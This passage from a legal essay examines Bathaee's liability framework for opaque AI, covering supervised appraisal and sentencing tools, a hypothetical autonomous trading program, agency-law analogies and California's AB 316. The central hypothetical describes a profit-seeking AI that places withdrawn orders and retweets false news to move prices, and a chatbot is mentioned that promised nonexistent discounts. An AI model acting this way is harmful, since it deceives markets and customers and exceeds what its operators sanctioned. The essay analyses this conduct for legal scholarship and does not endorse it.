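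Bathaee has a good reply. He defines supervision by the degree of human involvement, so a court could decide that a few seconds of attention is not enough. Even if the court accepted that as supervision, it would still ask whether the bank relied on the AI reasonably, and approving every figure without reading it is an obvious example of blind reliance. Htin offers more precise standards that a court could use. Companies would have to design the supervisor's job around human limitations and train people to respond when the AI fails. A sentencing system might require judges to enter their own reasoning before it displays a risk score.

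This reply works when a claimant only has to prove carelessness or recklessness. It does not help under *Davis*, because a judge can rely unreasonably on AI without intending to discriminate.

The two examples also differ in whether responsibility falls on the person least able to prevent the harm. In the appraisal example, the defendant is the bank, which can test or replace its AI, not the employee who approves the figures. The judge has much less control, and in *Loomis* did not have access to the method behind the prediction. Bathaee still says that responsibility for a supervised decision "lies largely with the human decision-maker". His phrase "creator or user" also covers the developer, but he does not explain how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

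Other writers have suggested ways to assign liability for harm caused by AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would divide liability according to how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output. A company that removed a model's safeguards would bear more of the liability, and the original developer less. Htin would presume that the developer was negligent when harm cannot be explained, unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management process. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, proposes legislation to eliminate "human liability shields" and impose duties covering the design, testing and governance of AI.

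## When the AI acts on its own: the trading program that retweets false news

The bank and the judge could review an appraisal or a recommended sentence before adopting it, but in Bathaee's main example of an autonomous system, no one reviews the AI's decisions before they take effect. A designer uses deep neural networks to build a program whose only goal is to make a profit trading shares, and gives it live and historical prices, business news and a Twitter account.

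Within months the program makes money consistently. It places orders rapidly, completing some and withdrawing others, and it has learned to retweet news articles before and after it trades. The designer cannot tell what the retweets contribute. Then a stock that the program often trades crashes within seconds, and the program profits. Investors sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, alleging that the withdrawn orders manipulated the market and that some of the retweeted stories were false.

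### Why nobody intended the crash

The investors must prove scienter, the intent to deceive or manipulate. The designer can answer that he never asked for phantom orders or false news. The program can measure how far a story moves prices but cannot check whether it is true, and it may have learned that a certain kind of false story moves them most. If the program is a weak black box, an expert who probed it might discover which tweets it favoured, but not the strategy behind them. Showing that the designer should have restrained the program would not help the investors either, because carelessness does not satisfy a test of effect intent.

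The designer's defence is weaker than Bathaee suggests. In Bathaee's example, the designer apparently notices the withdrawn orders and the retweets before the crash, but leaves the program running because it is profitable. He then plans to tell the court that the retweeting surprised him. Surprise may excuse the first retweets, but not those he later allowed. Bathaee accepts elsewhere that ignoring signs of spoofing may be reckless enough to prove scienter. A designer who never looked at the program's behaviour would have a better defence than one who did, and this is the gap the sliding scale most needs to close.

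### Treating the program as an employee

A similar problem arose in agency law when employers gave general tasks to workers they could not watch. Bathaee quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone on a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine. The master is liable for the customer's illness, even if he did not order that particular sale, because he gave "impliedly a general command" to sell the wine. Courts later extended this vicarious liability to deliberate wrongs that a worker commits at least partly to further the employer's business. The negligent-principal rule, by contrast, holds the employer liable only for its own carelessness.

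An instruction to make money is a general command of the same kind. Bathaee would impose vicarious liability on the creator or user of autonomous AI when a failure would be critical or would probably harm other people, as in medical procedures and highly interconnected markets. In less dangerous settings he prefers the negligent-principal rule, because holding people liable when they weren't careless would discourage many useful applications.

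Bathaee discusses the trading program under the more lenient rule, although it seems to belong under vicarious liability because the stock market is highly interconnected. He asks whether it was reasonable to let the program tweet, and whether its creator should have noticed the risk and taken precautions. The investors would have a good case even under that rule. The creator gave a profit-seeking program a way to publish to the market, and he could have disconnected the account or had someone approve each post.

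Vicarious liability also requires that the agent has committed a tort, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A human trader who spread false news to move a price would commit fraud, and the trader's employer would be liable for it. A program has no intent, so it commits no fraud for which its owner could be vicariously liable.

One way to fill this gap is to attribute intent to the program. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would have courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a claim against a human requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead hold the people who design, maintain and run the AI to a standard of reasonable care. Their argument is relevant to Bathaee's proposal but is not a reply to it.

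Ayres and Balkin think the law tests people's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that someone prosecuted for online threats must have understood that the words were threatening. Otherwise people might censor themselves for fear of a mistaken prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution does not deter it from speaking.

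Fear of prosecution can still deter the program's owner, who may give up lawful trades to avoid the risk. Criminal securities fraud carries up to 25 years in prison. Bathaee says effect-intent tests should accept evidence of negligence when AI is autonomous, and he makes no exception for criminal charges. Making a careless owner compensate investors is much easier to justify than sending that owner to prison.

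Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower a person's duty of care. Under Bathaee's negligent-principal rule, it can. A firm whose employee spreads false rumours to help the business may be liable however carefully it supervised that employee, while a firm whose AI does the same would be liable only if it had been careless.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) also uses agency law as a guide to when the people who design, deploy or supervise AI should be liable. It considers holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones doing the same work. A purpose-built trading program would then face a stricter test than a general assistant asked to trade. The paper warns that this might leave companies with fewer resources to build the specialised agents, which may then be less reliable.

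### From foreseeable harm to conceivable harm

The investors must also prove causation. Bathaee thinks it unrealistic to ask whether the designer could have foreseen what an opaque program would do. For unsupervised black-box AI, he would instead ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of deploying such a system at all. He describes the question as "one of conceivability, not foreseeability".

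Those are two different tests. Anyone who lets an opaque, profit-seeking program trade and post in public can foresee that it might distort a price, so the investors should pass the first test. That test is close to the existing rule that a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, so it is a modest reform.

The second test excludes almost nothing. Suppose the program retweets a false report of a chemical leak at a factory, and a driver fleeing the town hits a cyclist. Somebody could have conceived of that accident, so the test would not exclude it. But Bathaee describes proximate cause as a protection against liability for "the flukes of chance", so the first test fits the rest of his article better.

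The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how the law applies to new technology, has kept the ordinary test of foreseeability. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks developers or deployers would very probably be liable for harm caused by autonomous AI, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce adds that much will depend on how autonomous the AI is and how closely people supervised it, or should have. A court can therefore consider autonomy and supervision, which matter to Bathaee, without replacing the foreseeability test.

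Neither version of his test helps the investors prove that the program moved the price. Other traders and algorithms may have been active in the same few seconds. Ramakrishnan notes that a claimant must also connect the harm to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. The investors would have to show that more testing, or disconnecting the Twitter account, would have prevented their losses.

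Courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a ship's captain who chose not to attempt a rescue after a crew member fell overboard. Nobody noticed the absence until more than five hours after the crew member was last seen, so a rescue might well have failed, but the court awarded full damages.

Ramakrishnan names Bathaee among the scholars who think opacity is a serious obstacle to negligence claims. He replies that courts don't need to unravel a black-box algorithm, just as they don't need to unravel the human mind. They can examine a company's policies, its decision to release a product and its accident rates. This is a good answer, but the pages he cites are where Bathaee himself turns to negligence, so the two scholars disagree less than the citation suggests.

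Bathaee and Ramakrishnan differ more on what should count as evidence of carelessness. Bathaee says that deploying a black box may be enough, while Ramakrishnan would look at what the AI did. Under his proposed malfunction doctrine, a claimant could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the AI acted much like a person committing a crime or a deliberate tort, or if it clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. He would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury caused by AI conduct that resembles serious human wrongdoing.

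Spreading false news and trading on the result would plausibly qualify. The investors would need both changes because their losses are purely economic, and a jury could still decide against them. Ramakrishnan writes about developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots and agents, and a specialised trading network is a different product. But a court could apply his doctrine without first deciding how transparent or well supervised the AI was.

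### Changing one fact at a time

If a trader had to approve every order, the program would become supervised black-box AI. The investors would again have to prove scienter, although they could use the trader's blind reliance on the program as evidence. The Twitter account would still be unsupervised. Bathaee classifies whole systems and does not discuss partly supervised ones. A court could sensibly apply the ordinary tests to the orders and the looser ones to the retweets.

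Suppose that nobody approves the orders, but researchers find a way to read the model. Under Bathaee's table, the intent tests loosen and the negligent-principal rule applies. If they find that the model favours stories that move prices, whether or not they are true, a designer who knew this and kept running it would be close to intending the result. If they find instead that the retweets played no part in the trading strategy, the designer has a stronger defence.

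In a third variation, the program is still opaque and trades by itself, but an employee monitors it and can switch it off. Many firms would probably choose this arrangement. Bathaee's text applies the negligent-principal rule to this case, but in his table the result depends on whether the employee's role counts as "more" or "less" supervision.

| The trading program | Rule in Bathaee's text | Rule in Bathaee's table |
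|---|---|---|
| Opaque, and a trader approves each order | Intent depends on whether using the AI in this way was justified. | Using the AI without understanding it is evidence of intent and foreseeability. |
| Opaque, and an employee can switch it off | The negligent-principal rule applies. | The rule above applies if this is "more" supervision, and the rule below if it is "less". |
| Opaque, and nobody monitors it | Liability depends on whether it was reasonable to deploy the AI at all. | Liability is broad, and the creator or user bears the risks of opacity. |
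| Readable, and nobody monitors it | Liability depends on whether it was reasonable to deploy the AI at all. | The intent tests loosen, and the negligent-principal rule applies. |

The table and the four categories in the text also leave out danger, even though it determines whether Bathaee would apply vicarious liability or the negligent-principal rule to autonomous AI. His proposal depends on three factors, but he never combines all three in one scheme.

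A scale with more steps would make the monitored program easier to place. In *Levels of Autonomy*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024) proposed such a scale for AI agents, based on the law of self-driving vehicles. A later version, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) by the think tank Interface, has five levels, from narrow tools that the user closely oversees to agents that decide and act with minimal human involvement. The monitored program would probably fall near the middle. Interface acknowledges that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure an agent's autonomy.

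### How strict liability returns

Bathaee concedes that vicarious liability for dangerous AI would be "functionally equivalent to a strict liability regime". He had rejected strict liability only as a blanket rule, so he does not formally contradict himself. Limiting strict liability to dangerous uses also answers part of his objection, because developers of most other AI would have less to fear.

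Bathaee uses trading to show that strict liability is unsuitable, basing his argument about insurance and precautions largely on Yadav's study of trading algorithms. He then proposes strict liability for highly interconnected markets without answering that argument.

Shavell's point about activity levels is a better defence for Bathaee. An owner who cannot predict an AI system's mistakes can still decide not to use it, or to give it less freedom. Bathaee comes close to saying this when he argues that owners should bear the risk because they used the AI despite its unpredictability.

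Chen and Hua found that higher liability can curb excessive autonomy, which supports that reasoning. Their 2024 working paper, *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, concerns semi-autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, where either the AI or its human user can cause an accident that injures a third party. In the version published in The Economic Journal, they conclude that a well-designed rule can produce both an efficient level of autonomy and balanced research into reducing AI's general risk.

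The exception is research aimed specifically at extreme risks, for which no liability rule is fully efficient. This is awkward for Bathaee, who relies most on liability where a failure would do the most harm. The trading program might cause an ordinary loss, such as costing a few investors some money, or an extreme one, such as a crash that its owner could never pay for.

Strict liability could also return in less dangerous settings. If using a black box is enough to prove carelessness, and any conceivable harm is enough for causation, the owner of an opaque autonomous system has little left to argue. A court could avoid this by weighing opacity alongside testing, monitoring and limits on what the AI may do.

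Under Bathaee's rule for unsupervised AI, the victim may recover nothing if a court decides that deploying the system was reasonable. If the court finds it unreasonable, the owner pays even for effects that nobody could foresee. Two very similar systems could therefore lead to opposite outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a sliding scale.

### Who pays

The designer of the trading program also appears to run it, but the designer and the user are often different. For example, a software company might build the program and sell it to an investment firm, which connects it to Twitter. Bathaee's phrase "creator or user" does not make clear which of them would pay.

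Interface would make the user mainly responsible for agents at the first three levels and shift liability towards developers at the top two. It takes the idea from British law, which protects the person in a self-driving car from liability while the car drives itself. An insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer. Victims may struggle to identify which developer was at fault, so Interface suggests that courts will often need to hold the developers jointly responsible.

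On Bathaee's scale, greater autonomy makes liability easier to establish, while on Interface's it also changes who is liable. The two ideas are compatible. Interface warns, however, that users who expect to escape liability may deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly, so it would still require them to choose and oversee agents with care. The software company might then bear most of the investors' losses, but the investment firm would be responsible for connecting the program to Twitter. The comparison with cars is limited because British regulators must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it can use the roads, whereas AI agents need no such approval.

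One company may train a general model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin would give each a duty suited to its role. This would also help with the trading program, since the company that chose its training data may have had no say in whether the program could tweet.

### Reliance and standing

Bathaee's scale does little to help claimants who must connect their injury to someone else's conduct. If an investment fund's AI bought shares in a company that lied about a sham research project, the fund must still show that it relied on the lie. If the fund kept a copy of the AI, an expert could change the inputs and see whether the decision changed. The claim will probably fail if there is no copy or the AI is a strong black box.

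Bathaee names these tests in the title of his final subsection on causation but discusses only proximate cause in the text. His example involves privately traded shares, where the problem is worst. For shares traded on an efficient public market, the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) lets courts presume that investors relied on a price that reflected the company's public statements.

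Bathaee also proposes no remedy for claimants who cannot meet the constitutional standing requirement to trace their injury to the defendant's conduct. He imagines a government agency that uses opaque AI to allocate oil-drilling rights. A neighbouring landowner whose property is damaged might be unable to challenge the regulation, because nobody can explain how the AI chose the site.

The example is less troubling than Bathaee suggests. The landowner has to trace the damage to the regulation, not to the AI's reasons for it. If the regulation allowed an oil company to drill next door and the drilling caused the damage, the connection is clear even if the choice of site can't be explained. Standing would be harder to prove if it were unclear whether the regulation had changed anyone's behaviour. Congress could not solve that problem by loosening the test, because the requirement comes from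 the Constitution.

The legal changes that Bathaee concedes are necessary would be difficult to make. For the trading program alone, Congress would have to let investors recover for fraud without proving scienter. Applying the same approach to *Washington v. Davis* would require changing constitutional doctrine, which an ordinary statute cannot do.

### California's narrower reform

California has made a much smaller change. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a claimant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

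The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was thinking of harm to children, not securities fraud. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), her office quoted her on AI that had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

The trade group TechNet objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of an earlier draft, that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". The committee called the defence theoretical, said nobody appeared to have used it in California and doubted it would succeed. Its closest example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a chatbot that had promised customers nonexistent discounts. The tribunal rejected the argument.

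The final text of AB 316 is more cautious than the draft. According to the California Senate's floor analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Under AB 316, the trading program's designer could not escape liability by arguing that the program acted on its own, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Bathaee's causation test would restrict the foreseeability argument.

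AB 316 would not help the investors prove scienter either, even if they could sue under California law instead of the federal statute. The designer would deny that he intended to deceive anyone, which is different from blaming the program. In its analysis, the committee cited Ayres and Balkin when it asked how claims that require intent, including fraud, should work when AI causes the harm, but the legislature passed the bill without answering.
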